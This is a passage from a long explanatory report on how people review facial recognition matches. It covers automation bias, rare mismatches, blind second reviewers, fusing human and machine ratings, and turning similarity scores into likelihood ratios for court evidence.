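| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

People mostly disregarded the machine that was almost always wrong when the pairs were easier, but on the harder pairs it lowered their scores by 16 percentage points, more than twice as much as the accurate machine raised them. Those who had judged the harder pairs also found accurate and inaccurate machines about equally useful. Each figure comes from only 20 people, whose scores varied widely, so the figures are rough. But Barragan and colleagues likewise found that an algorithm's decision influenced people more when masks made the faces harder to compare.

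A system that is right about half the time is more plausible than one that is wrong 95 percent of the time, which nobody would buy. A PND search may do no better than half when the gallery holds few of the people police are looking for. Police stills are also often harder to judge than anything in this experiment.

### When mismatches are rare

People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatches when half of all face pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when only a tenth of the pairs were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

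Signal detection theory explains why. A reviewer who wants as many correct answers as possible should set the criterion at

*c* = ln(*P*(different) / *P*(same)) / *d'*

where *P*(different) and *P*(same) are the shares of the two kinds of pair. Take a *d'* of 1.5. If the two kinds are equally common, the best criterion is 0 and the reviewer gets 77 percent of all pairs right. If only a tenth are mismatches, the best criterion is about −1.5. Overall accuracy rises to 91 percent, but the reviewer now accepts 76 percent of the mismatches. Leaning towards "same" is a sensible way to collect correct answers and a bad way to catch impostors, which is why an overall accuracy figure can mislead an agency that wants to catch them.

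Mueller and colleagues tested how a machine's answers affect this tendency. They showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of men's faces, of which 16 were mismatches, and told them roughly how rare the mismatches were. Participants rated each pair first on their own and then with the output of a real algorithm, which was right on every pair. One group saw the algorithm's similarity score, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved about equally in *d'*. Nobody got every pair right, even though all had learned that the algorithm was over 99.9 percent accurate in tests.

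The group that saw only labels leaned further towards "match" and made more errors on the mismatches. The difference already appeared in the ratings people gave before seeing the machine's output for a pair, so it presumably came from what they had seen on earlier pairs.

In the paper's last experiment, another 111 people judged the same faces without a machine's answer, and their lean towards "match" did not differ significantly from that of the label group. This suggests a weaker conclusion than the title's claim that automated recognition "can bias users". The rarity of mismatches may have caused the lean by itself, and the scores may have reduced it. The groups took part in separate experiments, so differences between the people could also have affected the results.

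Nearly all live alerts in London are correct, so officers have good reason to expect a match. Most PND searches end without a match, and the same logic suggests that operators will lean towards rejecting candidates and miss some true matches. These expectations may therefore protect innocent people who appear on a PND candidate list, but put those wrongly flagged by a live camera at risk of being accepted as a match.

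### Scores, rank and a candidate's record

Police facial recognition software may show reviewers other information alongside a candidate's face. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave 149 people in the United States two simulated searches. Each search used a real surveillance image as the probe and three look-alikes, all presumably innocent, as candidates.

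In one search, the three candidates had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the face with the top score as most similar to the probe, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. But the scores did not change whom they identified. Each candidate received about a third of the identifications, and only a quarter of people said none of the three was the perpetrator.

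The candidate with a score of 98 always came first, the one with 90 second and the one with 84 third, so position might explain the ratings as well as the score does. A fingerprint experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe gives better evidence on position. Researchers shuffled the results of automated fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

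In the other search, the candidates had randomly assigned biographies, which said that one had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time, and one had served in the Coast Guard. People most often misidentified the man with the criminal record. The biographies' overall effect on similarity ratings fell just short of statistical significance. In a six-item check on what they had read, 128 of the 149 people made at least two errors, so many may have paid little attention to the details.

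If a candidate's criminal record sways the reviewer and the investigator later treats that record as separate support for the match, the same fact counts twice. The record may be relevant to the case, but it is not evidence of whether the two photographs show the same person.

### Hiding the output and judging first

The tests with faces give little support to hiding the similarity score as a way to reduce the machine's influence. Adding a score to the label made no significant difference in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, and it seems to have reduced the tendency to answer "match" in Mueller and colleagues' study. A score can show that a match barely passed the threshold. If an agency hides the score but leaves the word "match" on the screen, reviewers lose this warning and still see the label that influences them.

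Hiding the whole output also means shuffling the candidate list, because the order of the faces reveals the ranking. Some fingerprint examiners recommend this, and the evidence for it comes from the fingerprint experiment. With faces, however, shuffling can remove useful information. If the photographs are good and the gallery holds the right person, the PND's algorithm almost always ranks that person first. The top rank is much less useful if the image is a blurred still or the person has never been in custody.

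Several experiments have asked people to judge faces before seeing the machine's answer, and that answer still influenced them. Volunteers in Hua and colleagues' study sometimes changed correct first answers to wrong ones, and so did volunteers in Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' study when the pairs were hard. These experiments had no comparison group that saw the machine's answer from the start, so they do not show whether judging first reduces its influence. A more certain benefit of judging first is a record of the reviewer's independent judgement. An agency can keep that first answer, combine it with the machine's score afterwards, and require a reason for any change.

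A reviewer cannot judge the faces on a candidate list before seeing any of the machine's answer, because the machine selected those faces. Forensic scientists have a related procedure called linear sequential unmasking. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for faces but did not test it. The examiner studies the crime-scene material alone and writes down its distinctive features, then sees the suspect's material and documents any change of mind. A PND operator could describe the ears, hairline and scars in the still before opening the list. This would make it harder to find a feature in a blurred image only after seeing it on a candidate.

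### A second reviewer

A second reviewer should not know what the first one decided. Howard and colleagues found that a human's decision shifts later judgements as much as a computer's. Curley and colleagues showed 195 online participants short videos like CCTV footage, each followed by a face, and in some trials told them what a supposed super-recogniser had decided. When the face did match and the supposed super-recogniser had said so, participants were more accurate, more confident and faster. Being better at recognising faces did not reduce the effect, but only one participant scored like a super-recogniser, so the study provides little evidence about whether real experts would resist it.

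These results support keeping the second reviewer blind, but they do not measure how many errors a blind reviewer would catch. A blind reviewer will catch fewer than multiplying the two reviewers' error rates suggests, because some pairs are hard for everybody. If the second reviewer receives only pairs that the first accepted, the second will know the first's answer, so an agency would have to mix in rejected pairs. The investigating officer who looks at a PND match knows that an operator has already accepted it, and so cannot serve as a blind check.

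### Training on errors and planted test cases

Telling people how accurate a system is seems to do little to help them use it. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people used the aid about equally well whether or not they knew its accuracy. Warning people that the system has changed might help more. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues gave some people a machine that began at 95 percent accuracy and fell to 50 percent and then 5 percent. On the easier pairs, people who got a notice of each change lost one percentage point of accuracy, while the others lost four. The researchers conclude that a notice can prevent automation bias, but this difference is weak evidence because each group had only 20 people.

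Introductory training could also show reviewers a system's actual false matches, with the correct answers. Research on automation in other fields has found that people learn how far to trust a system partly by seeing it succeed and fail. None of these face experiments trained people this way. Short courses rarely improve face matching itself, so such training might teach reviewers when to be suspicious without making them better at telling faces apart.

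Face-matching units could also borrow a test from airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. Adding pairs with known answers to the daily work would show how often each reviewer wrongly accepts two different people as a match, which ordinary casework rarely reveals. Planted mismatches might also counteract the rarity of real ones, but that would take many of them. To make a tenth of its 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 wrong, the Metropolitan Police would have had to plant about 220, and in the laboratory people still missed nearly half of the mismatches when a tenth of pairs were mismatches. On the PND, planted true matches would be just as useful, to test whether operators have become too ready to answer "none of these".

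### From volunteers to professionals

Almost all the participants in these experiments were untrained volunteers who worked for a small fee, in a single short session, with nothing at stake. They may have taken less care than a police operator would. Mueller and colleagues think that border officials who know the consequences of admitting an impostor might be less inclined to answer "match". Carragher and Hancock defend the use of untrained volunteers by arguing that many professionals match faces no better than their volunteers do. White and colleagues' results support this argument, since the passport officers they tested scored the same as untrained people on candidate lists.

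Earlier answers probably influence ordinary reviewers too. Fingerprint examiners are professionals, yet both the order of a list and outside information swayed them. In one study, they changed 17 percent of their earlier judgements after being told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Forensic face examiners may be less susceptible because they have far more time and answer more cautiously, but none of these experiments tested them with a machine's answer in view.

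Results from volunteers are a less reliable guide to how often professionals overrule a correct machine. Experience with an accurate aid builds trust, so officers who handle live alerts may come to overrule the system less often than the volunteers did and accept more of its rare errors. Police National Database (PND) operators routinely reject candidate matches, so they may come to overrule the system more often.

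## Ways of combining machine and human judgements

In a PND search, the software picks the candidates and the operator then accepts or rejects them. Edakoth and colleagues call this sequential, because one has to finish before the other can start. In the alternative, which they call pooled, the person and the machine judge the same two faces separately, and a simple calculation combines their answers.

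### What review in sequence loses

If a system shows a reviewer only the word "match", the reviewer can't tell how high the pair scored, and never sees pairs that scored just below the threshold. The reviewer's yes or no then doesn't record how sure the reviewer was. The experiments with decision aids found that seeing the machine's answer shifts people's judgements, so the reviewer's answer is not fully independent of the machine's.

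Fusion combines separate judgements of the same pair into one, and it keeps this information if both partners answer on a scale. Carragher and Hancock (2026) explain in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* why two yes-or-no answers are not enough. If the answers agree, combining them changes nothing, and if they disagree, the tie can only be broken at random. With ratings, a confident "same" can outweigh a hesitant "different".

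Two people can also combine their judgements by talking. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, call this social fusion and cite earlier experiments in which it raised accuracy about as much as averaging did. Unlike talking, averaging also works when one of the judgements comes from a machine.

### Fusion step by step

First, the person rates each pair of faces, for example from 1 (sure they are different people) to 5 (sure they are the same person), without seeing the machine's answer. The machine separately gives each pair a similarity score. The next step puts that score on the person's scale:

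*ŝ* = (*s* − *s*min) / (*s*max − *s*min) × (*h*max − *h*min) + *h*min

Here *s* is the machine's score for the pair, *s*min and *s*max are its lowest and highest scores on the whole test, and *h*min and *h*max are the lowest and highest human ratings. The fused rating is the average of *ŝ* and the person's rating.

Suppose the machine's scores on a test run from 0.20 to 1.00. For a pair that scores 0.40, the formula gives (0.20 / 0.80) × 4 + 1 = 2. These are three pairs from such a test:

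| Pair | Machine's score | Rescaled score | Person's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, same person | 0.40 | 2.0 | 5 | 3.50 |
| B, same person | 0.90 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| C, different people | 0.50 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.25 |

The last step is to measure AUC, which here depends on comparing each same-person pair, A and B, with C. The machine rates only B above C, and the person rates only A above C, so each has an AUC of 0.5. Averaging their ratings puts both A and B above C, which gives an AUC of 1.

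Review in sequence would get all three pairs wrong. With a threshold of 0.45, the machine would never report pair A. The reviewer would accept C and reject B because they were unsure about it. A cut-off of 3.4 on the averages would get all three right.

Fusion works in this example because the person and the machine make different mistakes. If the person had given pair A a 3 instead of a 5, its average would have been 2.5, and fusion would have ranked it below C, as the machine did.

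The rescaling formula is also sensitive to outliers, because a single extreme machine score squeezes the others into a narrower range and so gives the person's ratings more influence. An agency would therefore have to fix the two ends of the range beforehand, from a large test, rather than recalculate them from each day's cases.

### Which people improve the machine

Interest in fusion grew after Phillips, Yates and colleagues compared professionals with machines in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018). They tested 57 forensic examiners, 30 facial reviewers, 13 super-recognisers, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students on 20 difficult pairs of faces. According to Forensic Magazine's *Who is Better at Face Recognition*, an algorithm from 2015 did about as well as the average student, one from 2016 matched the fingerprint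 examiners, and the better of two from 2017 matched the best face examiners. NIST, where several of the researchers work, reported that trained people did best when paired with a computer rather than another person, which surprised the researchers.

That result is an average, and some combinations in such studies do worse than the better partner alone. The 2025 experiment tested whether these could be predicted. It reused 73 people's answers to 84 pairs of faces. In half of the pairs, both faces belonged to the same person. The participants were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students, and 14 people without face training who were attending a meeting of the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group. Each person had seen each pair for 30 seconds and rated it on a five-point scale. The machine was a 2015 neural network whose AUC of 0.947 on the same pairs was higher than that of most of the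 people.

Phillips and colleagues defined the benefit of fusion as the AUC of the averaged ratings minus the AUC of the better partner. The benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy between the partners grew. The correlation between gap and benefit was −0.90 for the 73 combinations of a person with the machine, and −0.74 for all 2,628 possible pairs of people. Their proximal accuracy rule is to combine two judgements only when the partners are about equally accurate.

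The best results came from averaging the machine's ratings with those of people whose AUC was within 0.092 of its own. A person with an AUC of 0.855 could therefore still improve on the results of a machine with an AUC of 0.947, but an agency that used only the more accurate of the two would have ignored that person's ratings.

| Arrangement | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
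| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| People within 0.092 averaged with the machine, which otherwise decides alone | 0.969 | 0.947 |
| People in the best possible pairs, without the machine | 0.973 | just under 0.947 |

The averages in the table are close together, and selective fusion and the best human pairs did not differ significantly. Selective fusion mainly raised the lowest scores. When everyone worked with the machine, 18 of the 73 combinations were less accurate than the machine alone. The human pairs did so well only because a computer had searched for the best way to pair the whole group. Random pairs of people averaged 0.946, no better than the machine.

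The figure of 0.969 is probably somewhat higher than everyday use would give. Phillips and colleagues tried different limits, kept the one with the highest average, and reported that average for the same people and the same faces. On new faces, some people near the limit would fall on the wrong side of it.

They repeated the analysis with the 184 people from the 2018 experiment and that study's best algorithm, which had an AUC of 0.958. The rule held again, with a correlation of −0.85, but the limit was about twice as large, at 0.188, so a person with an AUC of only 0.770 could improve the machine's accuracy. Selective fusion produced an average AUC of 0.975, while fusing everyone produced 0.944, which is lower than the machine's AUC alone. An agency may therefore lose accuracy if it averages every employee's ratings with a good algorithm's without testing the employees first.

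### Where the limit comes from

Signal detection theory helps to explain why the limit exists and why it differs between tests. Suppose the ratings of the person and the machine vary equally around their averages, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. If *d'*M is the machine's sensitivity and *d'*P the person's, then the sensitivity of the average is

*d'* = (*d'*M + *d'*P) / √(2(1 + *ρ*))

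The average beats the machine when

*d'*P > (√(2(1 + *ρ*)) − 1) × *d'*M

If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the factor in front of *d'*M is 0.41, so a person can be useful with less than half of the machine's sensitivity. In this model, a machine with an AUC of 0.947 has a *d'* of about 2.3, so anyone with a *d'* above 0.95, or an AUC above 0.75, would help.

Phillips and colleagues found a stricter limit, 0.855, in their main experiment. In the model, it corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37. The more generous limit in the replication corresponds to almost no correlation. These are rough estimates, because five-point ratings don't follow neat bell curves and the rescaling formula doesn't make the two sets of ratings equally variable. But they suggest the limit depends on how often the partners misjudge the same faces, as well as on how accurate each one is.

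The limit also depends on weighting the two ratings equally. With a correlation of 0.37, averaging the ratings of a machine with an AUC of 0.947 and a person with an AUC of 0.855 only matches the machine's AUC. If the machine's rating is weighted at 73 percent and the person's at 27 percent, the same model predicts an AUC of about 0.955.

More elaborate methods learn such weights from data. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model for image classification that accounts for differences in how people and machines express confidence. A later adaptation, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, also estimates the correlation between human and machine judgements. These methods require many cases with known answers for each reviewer, while a plain average requires only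 enough to decide whether that reviewer should take part.

### What stronger algorithms do to the rule

The network in the main experiment is far weaker than the software that agencies now buy. The same model gives a rough idea of how well a human reviewer must perform to improve on the results of a better machine.

| Machine's AUC | AUC the person needs if errors are independent | AUC the person needs if errors have a correlation of 0.37 | Largest possible gain |
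|---|---|---|---|
| 0.947 | 0.75 | 0.855 | 0.053 |
| 0.990 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.001 |

The forensic examiners in the European proficiency test had an average AUC of 0.91. Tests differ in difficulty, so that figure does not apply exactly to other tests, but it suggests that plain averaging with a machine at 0.999 would help few examiners' results and hurt many. The Idemia algorithm had an AUC of 1 in the National Physical Laboratory's test, so combining it with another judgement could not have improved its result there.

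*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) derives a similar restriction using different mathematics. According to its theorem, two partners who are each right 80 percent of the time can gain from combining only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8, and partners who are nearly perfect need errors that are almost uncorrelated. This condition is hard to meet with faces, because the false matches that pass a strict threshold tend to involve people who look alike to everyone.

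Towler and colleagues found more encouraging evidence. They compared how people and ten neural networks ranked the seven pairs of different people in the European test by similarity. Human experts tended to agree with each other, with an average correlation of 0.37. Between people and networks the correlation was about −0.2, so the networks tended to rate the pairs that looked more alike to people as less alike. Averaging the ratings of experts and networks gave AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99, and almost always beat a group of only people or only networks.

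However, that result rests on only seven pairs, and the networks were open-source. Dobolyi and colleagues' much larger study, which included commercial algorithms, found general agreement instead. Buyers would have to measure the overlap for their particular product, on images like their own. Fusion seems most promising with poor images, where the algorithm's lower accuracy leaves room for improvement, provided the person can still see something useful in them.

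### Adding a second person

Police, government and private agencies commonly use teams of human specialists instead, according to *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018). In the European test, forensic laboratories that submitted a group answer had an average AUC of 0.974, well above that of individual examiners. Towler and colleagues got similar accuracy by averaging the separate answers of two or three experts, so the laboratories' advantage may have come mostly from combining opinions rather than from better equipment.

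Asking a second person improves accuracy more than asking the same person again. In Carragher and Hancock's 2026 study, 113 people judged the same 80 pairs three times in one session. Individuals were right on 81.8 percent of pairs the first time. Averaging one person's three answers raised this to 84.0 percent, while averaging the answers of three different people raised it to 88.5 percent. Two people's ratings correlated at about 0.54, while one person's repeated ratings correlated at between 0.68 and 0.75. People repeat many of their own mistakes, so another person's answer adds more information than a repeated answer from the same person.

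Most of the improvement in that experiment was on same-person pairs. Groups of three wrongly accepted 18.3 percent of different-person pairs, not much less than the 21.3 percent that individuals accepted at first. The participants had drifted towards answering "same" as the session went on, and averaging does not remove a tendency that everyone shares. When another 83 people did the test once a week for three weeks, the drift was smaller, and groups of three cut false acceptances from 22.7 to 15.2 percent. Long sessions could therefore remove much of the protection that a second or third reviewer provides.

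### When both reviewers must accept

A common rule is to accept a match only if two reviewers separately accept it, and EU law requires a check by two people for some uses. The rule reduces false acceptances but increases missed matches. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers, whose error rates are realistic for difficult pairs, accepted 21 percent of the false matches in the strictest range and missed 33 percent of the true ones.

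If two such reviewers made independent errors, they would both accept a false match 0.21 × 0.21 = 4.4 percent of the time. They would both accept a true match 0.67 × 0.67 = 45 percent of the time, so requiring both to accept would miss 55 percent of true matches.

A single reviewer could also cut false acceptances to 4.4 percent by applying a stricter standard. Under the usual bell-curve model, the options compare as follows.

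| Rule | False matches accepted | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 33% |
| One reviewer with a stricter standard | 4.4% | 68% |
| Two reviewers, both must accept | 4.4% | 55% |
| Two reviewers, average of their ratings | 4.4% | 48% |

The second reviewer adds information that one reviewer could not supply just by being more cautious. But requiring both reviewers to accept a match loses some of this information, because it treats a reviewer who is nearly convinced the same as one who is certain that the faces differ. Averaging their ratings and applying a strict cut-off would miss fewer true matches for the same number of false acceptances.

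These two-reviewer figures assume independent errors, which is too optimistic even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose that half of the false matches show people who are only somewhat alike, and 2 percent of reviewers accept them, while the other half show close look-alikes, and 40 percent accept them. The average is still 21 percent. Two reviewers would both accept 0.04 percent of the first half and 16 percent of the second, or 8 percent overall, nearly twice the 4.4 percent expected if their errors were independent.

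More generally, if two reviewers each accept a share *p* of pairs and their answers have a correlation of *φ*, they both accept a share of *p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation between the reviewers' answers | False matches that both accept | True matches that at least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 8.6% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 44% |
| 1 | 21% | 33% |

With perfect correlation, the second reviewer changes nothing. Carragher and Hancock's figure of 0.54 doesn't apply directly to this table because it covers pairs of the same person as well as pairs of different people, and two reviewers who are usually right will agree for that reason alone. The correlation of 0.37 among Towler and colleagues' experts fits better because it covers only pairs of different people, but it describes ratings, not yes-or-no answers. A value between the second and third rows seems a reasonable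 guess for reviewers who don't know each other's answers.

Agreement between two people can therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes the case of Steve Talley, whom US police arrested after a series of bank robberies in 2014. His estranged ex-wife identified him in CCTV footage, and an FBI facial examiner later supported her identification. Talley was not the robber, but he suffered extensive injuries in the arrest and spent almost two months in maximum-security detention. If he looked like the man in the footage, his ex-wife and the examiner could have made the same mistake without influencing each other.

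### What an agency needs for fusion

Selective fusion depends on knowing how accurate each reviewer is, and a short test does not measure this well. By a standard formula, a person who scores 0.855 on 84 pairs has a true AUC between about 0.77 and 0.94. That margin of 0.08 on each side is almost as large as the 0.092 limit, so the agency could easily put the person in the wrong group. It would need to test each reviewer on several hundred pairs of images like those in its casework and run the algorithm on the same pairs. It would also have to work out its own limit, because the two experiments produced such different ones, and do so again whenever it changed the software.

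Reviewers also have to answer on a scale and use it in comparable ways. When ratings are simply averaged, a reviewer who nearly always answers 1 or 5, like the super-recognisers Hahn and colleagues tested, has more influence than a careful colleague who answers 2 or 4, whether or not the confidence is justified. Rescaling each person's ratings based on their test results could correct this.

Finally, the agency has to record the person's rating before showing them the machine's answer, because seeing it first may make them worse at correcting the machine's errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a large study of other tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans, compared groups of three people who worked unaided with groups who first saw an AI model's three best answers. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5 percent for the unaided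 groups and 61.7 percent for the assisted groups. But on the questions that the model got wrong when it worked alone, accuracy was 36.7 percent for the unaided groups and 20.6 percent for the assisted groups. The researchers caution that this was not a controlled comparison, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference.

Shi and colleagues also tried to choose between the human and machine answers to each question, mostly according to which seemed more reliable. Choosing perfectly every time would have raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but the methods they tested did slightly worse, on average, than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall. To benefit from the fact that people and machines make different mistakes, an agency therefore needs a way to tell which one is wrong in a given case, and confidence is an imperfect guide.

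Border checks and other one-to-one comparisons could meet these conditions fairly easily, since an officer can rate how well the traveller matches the passport photograph before seeing the score. Police searches are harder to adapt, because the system has already selected the candidates the reviewer sees. The fusion experiments all used separate pairs of faces, so the size of the gain on a list of 50 look-alikes is unknown.

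## What a reviewed match is worth as evidence

Once a reviewer has accepted a candidate, the investigator has a name and often a number attached to the match. In a stolen-car case in Jacksonville, Florida, facial recognition software flagged a man who lived 400 miles away as an "85 percent match", according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. The figure was presumably a similarity score, which is not the probability that he was the man in the surveillance footage, although it sounds like one.

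### Score, likelihood ratio and probability

A similarity score measures how alike two images are. On the scale in the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Computer assists NFI experts in comparing faces in photographs* (2022), 0 means completely different and 1 means exactly the same photo.

According to *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026), a similarity score has no forensic meaning until someone converts it into a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more probable the observed similarity is if the faces belong to the same person than if they belong to different people.

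The probability of identity, which is what the investigator wants to know, also depends on all the other evidence. The three are linked by a formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the candidate is the person in the probe before anyone considers the resemblance, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If the prior odds are 1 to 100,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives posterior odds of 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 percent. A ratio of 1,000,000 gives posterior odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 percent.

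The prosecutor's fallacy is to read a likelihood ratio of 1,000 as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the suspect is the right person. Here, it would turn a 1 percent probability into 99.9 percent. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) warn that very small prior odds can outweigh even a large ratio, much as a very strong alibi can.

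### Prior odds in a database search

In a database search, the prior odds depend on how many people are in the gallery and how likely it is to include the wanted person. Suppose a gallery contains 100,000 people, all equally likely beforehand to be the wanted person, and there is an even chance that one of them is. Each then has a prior probability of 1 in 200,000. If everyone except the top candidate scores low enough to be effectively ruled out, the only alternative is that the wanted person is not in the gallery, which has a prior probability of one half. The odds on the top candidate, before counting that candidate's own score, are therefore 1 to 100,000.

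If the chance that the gallery includes the right person is only 2 percent, those odds fall to about 1 to 4.9 million. A likelihood ratio of one million then gives a 17 percent chance that the candidate is the right person, instead of 91 percent.

The investigator has to estimate these odds from the facts of the case, such as where the crime happened and who could have been there. An investigator who starts from even odds because the candidate came top of the list, and then multiplies by the ratio for the candidate's score, counts that score twice.

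### From a score to a likelihood ratio

*Automated face recognition in forensic science* explains how to estimate the ratio. An analyst runs the software on many pairs of images known to show the same person, and on many known to show different people, and draws a curve through each set of scores. The likelihood ratio for a score *s* is the height of the same-person curve at that score divided by the height of the different-person curve:

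LR(*s*) = *f*(*s* | same person) / *f*(*s* | different people)

The imaginary algorithm with bell curves centred on 0.3 for different people and 0.8 for the same person, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, gives these results:

| Similarity score | Likelihood ratio | Chance of identity if prior odds are 1 to 100,000 | Chance of identity if prior odds are 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.001% | 9% |
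| 0.60 | 12 | 0.01% | 55% |
| 0.70 | 1,800 | 2% | over 99% |
| 0.80 | 270,000 | 73% | over 99.9% |

In a search of a large gallery, a score of 0.70 means a 2 percent chance that the match is correct, but in a case that already has a handful of suspects, the same score means near certainty. The largest likelihood ratios are also the least certain, because only about one stranger in 3.5 million would score above 0.80, and checking how often that happens would take an enormous test.

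The strength of the evidence also depends on the exact score. This algorithm puts 97.7 percent of same-person pairs and 0.13 percent of different-person pairs above a threshold of 0.60, so knowing only that a pair passed gives a likelihood ratio of about 720. A score of exactly 0.60 gives a ratio of only 12. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) distinguishes the two calculations and does not classify methods that use the areas of the score distributions beyond a given score as score-based likelihood ratios. If a pair barely passed, an investigator who sees only the word "match" could overstate the evidence by a factor of 60.

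### Which strangers and which photographs

To draw the different-person curve, the analyst must choose a set of strangers, called the relevant population. *Automated face recognition in forensic science* bases this choice on what the defence claims. If the defence says the person in the probe is somebody else, man or woman, the comparison images must include both sexes, even if the expert thinks the probe shows a woman. The analyst can compare these people with the probe, with the suspect's photograph or with each other. Comparing them with each other is easiest but gives the court the least information about the case.

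The same-person curve ideally comes from new pictures of the suspect, taken with the camera that recorded the crime. Analysts rarely get these, so they use pictures of other people. In one study the review describes, pictures of other people led to the same verbal level of support as the person's own pictures in 59 percent of cases on average, but in only 28.5 percent for two of the five people tested.

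Both curves also depend on image quality. Suppose that with CCTV stills the average score falls to 0.2 for different people and 0.5 for the same person. A score of 0.60 would then give a likelihood ratio of about 1,800, not 12, so curves from good photographs would understate the strength of the match. Poor images can also make a match look stronger than it is if they resemble each other. *From facial images of different quality to score based LR* (Ruifrok, Vergeer and Rodrigues, 2022) proposes a "confusion score", which measures how highly a probe image scores against low-quality pictures of other people. If those scores are high, a high score against the suspect is weak evidence of identity.

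*Improving the evidential value of low quality face images with aggregation* points out that most methods also ignore how common a type of face is in the relevant population. They give an ordinary-looking man and a very unusual-looking one the same ratio for the same score, though more strangers resemble the ordinary one. *Biometric score calibration for forensic face recognition* concludes that analysts must explicitly define the images they use to calculate ratios, because the ratios vary significantly with those images.

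### How well calibrated the ratios are

Ratios are well calibrated if results given a ratio of 100 really do occur 100 times as often with same-person pairs as with different-person pairs. Researchers usually measure this, together with the power to tell the pairs apart, by the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

*C*llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

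A perfect system scores 0, and one that always gives an uninformative ratio of 1 scores 1. Confident mistakes carry a large penalty. A ratio of 1,000 for two different people adds about 10 to the second sum, while the same ratio for a true match adds about 0.001 to the first.

*Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, 2024) tested three open research models on a 2015 European proficiency test that compared mugshots with CCTV video. The 18 human experts who took the test had a log-likelihood-ratio cost of about 0.46, where lower is better. At best, ArcFace scored close to 1, which makes its ratios almost worthless, while FaceNet scored 0.8 and QMagFace 0.13. Whether the software did much worse or much better than the experts therefore depended on the model. The 0.13 was the best result from several settings on only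 17 comparisons, so it probably overstates how well QMagFace performs.

The researchers also sharpened the faces with CodeFormer, a program that fills in missing detail. This raised the pictures' quality ratings but made the likelihood ratios worse. Using several images of the same person seems to work better than sharpening one. *Embedding Aggregation for Forensic Facial Comparison* (2023) reports that combining images lowered a measure of error in the likelihood ratios for CCTV images from 0.249 to as little as 0.012.

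These results don't apply to the scores that police software displays. A police force would need curves for its own software, measured on images like its own stills, before it could assign a ratio to an "85 percent match".

### What examiners' words mean

Examiners usually report their conclusions in words. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Comparison Opinions* provides a five-level scale for the United States, from strong support for different sources, through inconclusive, to strong support for a common source. Sims, in *DM SAC Standard Guide for Image Comparison Opinions*, defines the top level as similarities that far outweigh the differences and are "much more probable" if the images show the same source. An examiner may add a numerical likelihood ratio, but must then describe the statistical model behind it. The OSAC guide refers examiners to FISWG's guidelines for how to document an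 opinion.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) also recommends reporting how strongly the evidence supports each explanation. Its proficiency tests use an 11-point scale, with a range of likelihood ratios for each level. According to *Forensic Facial Comparison*, Australian experts are only allowed to describe what they see, while South African police use a five-point scale that takes into account how suitable the images are for comparison.

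The same words can stand for very different numbers. Aggadi and colleagues cite a scale from the Association of Forensic Science Providers on which "strong support" means a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. The UK Forensic Science Regulator's guidance equates "much more probable", the phrase in the American definition, with 100 to 1,000. A technical review of the draft for OSAC also found no data on how accurately or consistently practitioners apply OSAC's scale.

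Aggadi and colleagues used test results to calculate how strong examiners' conclusions are as evidence. For each pair of faces, they fitted a bell curve to all the examiners' answers on a scale of support. They added up the curves for same-person pairs and, separately, those for different-person pairs, then divided the first total by the second at each pair's average answer. The ratios for same-person pairs ran from 0.9 to 27 in the 2018 experiment by Phillips, Yates and colleagues, and from 0.8 to 50 in two European tests. For the pair with the ratio of 50, 93 percent of examiners chose a label that implied a higher ratio.

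The published answers also allow a direct count of errors.

| Examiners' answers | 57 examiners, 2018 experiment | 60 examiners, 2022 European test |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, any support for "same person" | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| Different people, "strong support" or more for "same person" | 0.9% | 5.7% |
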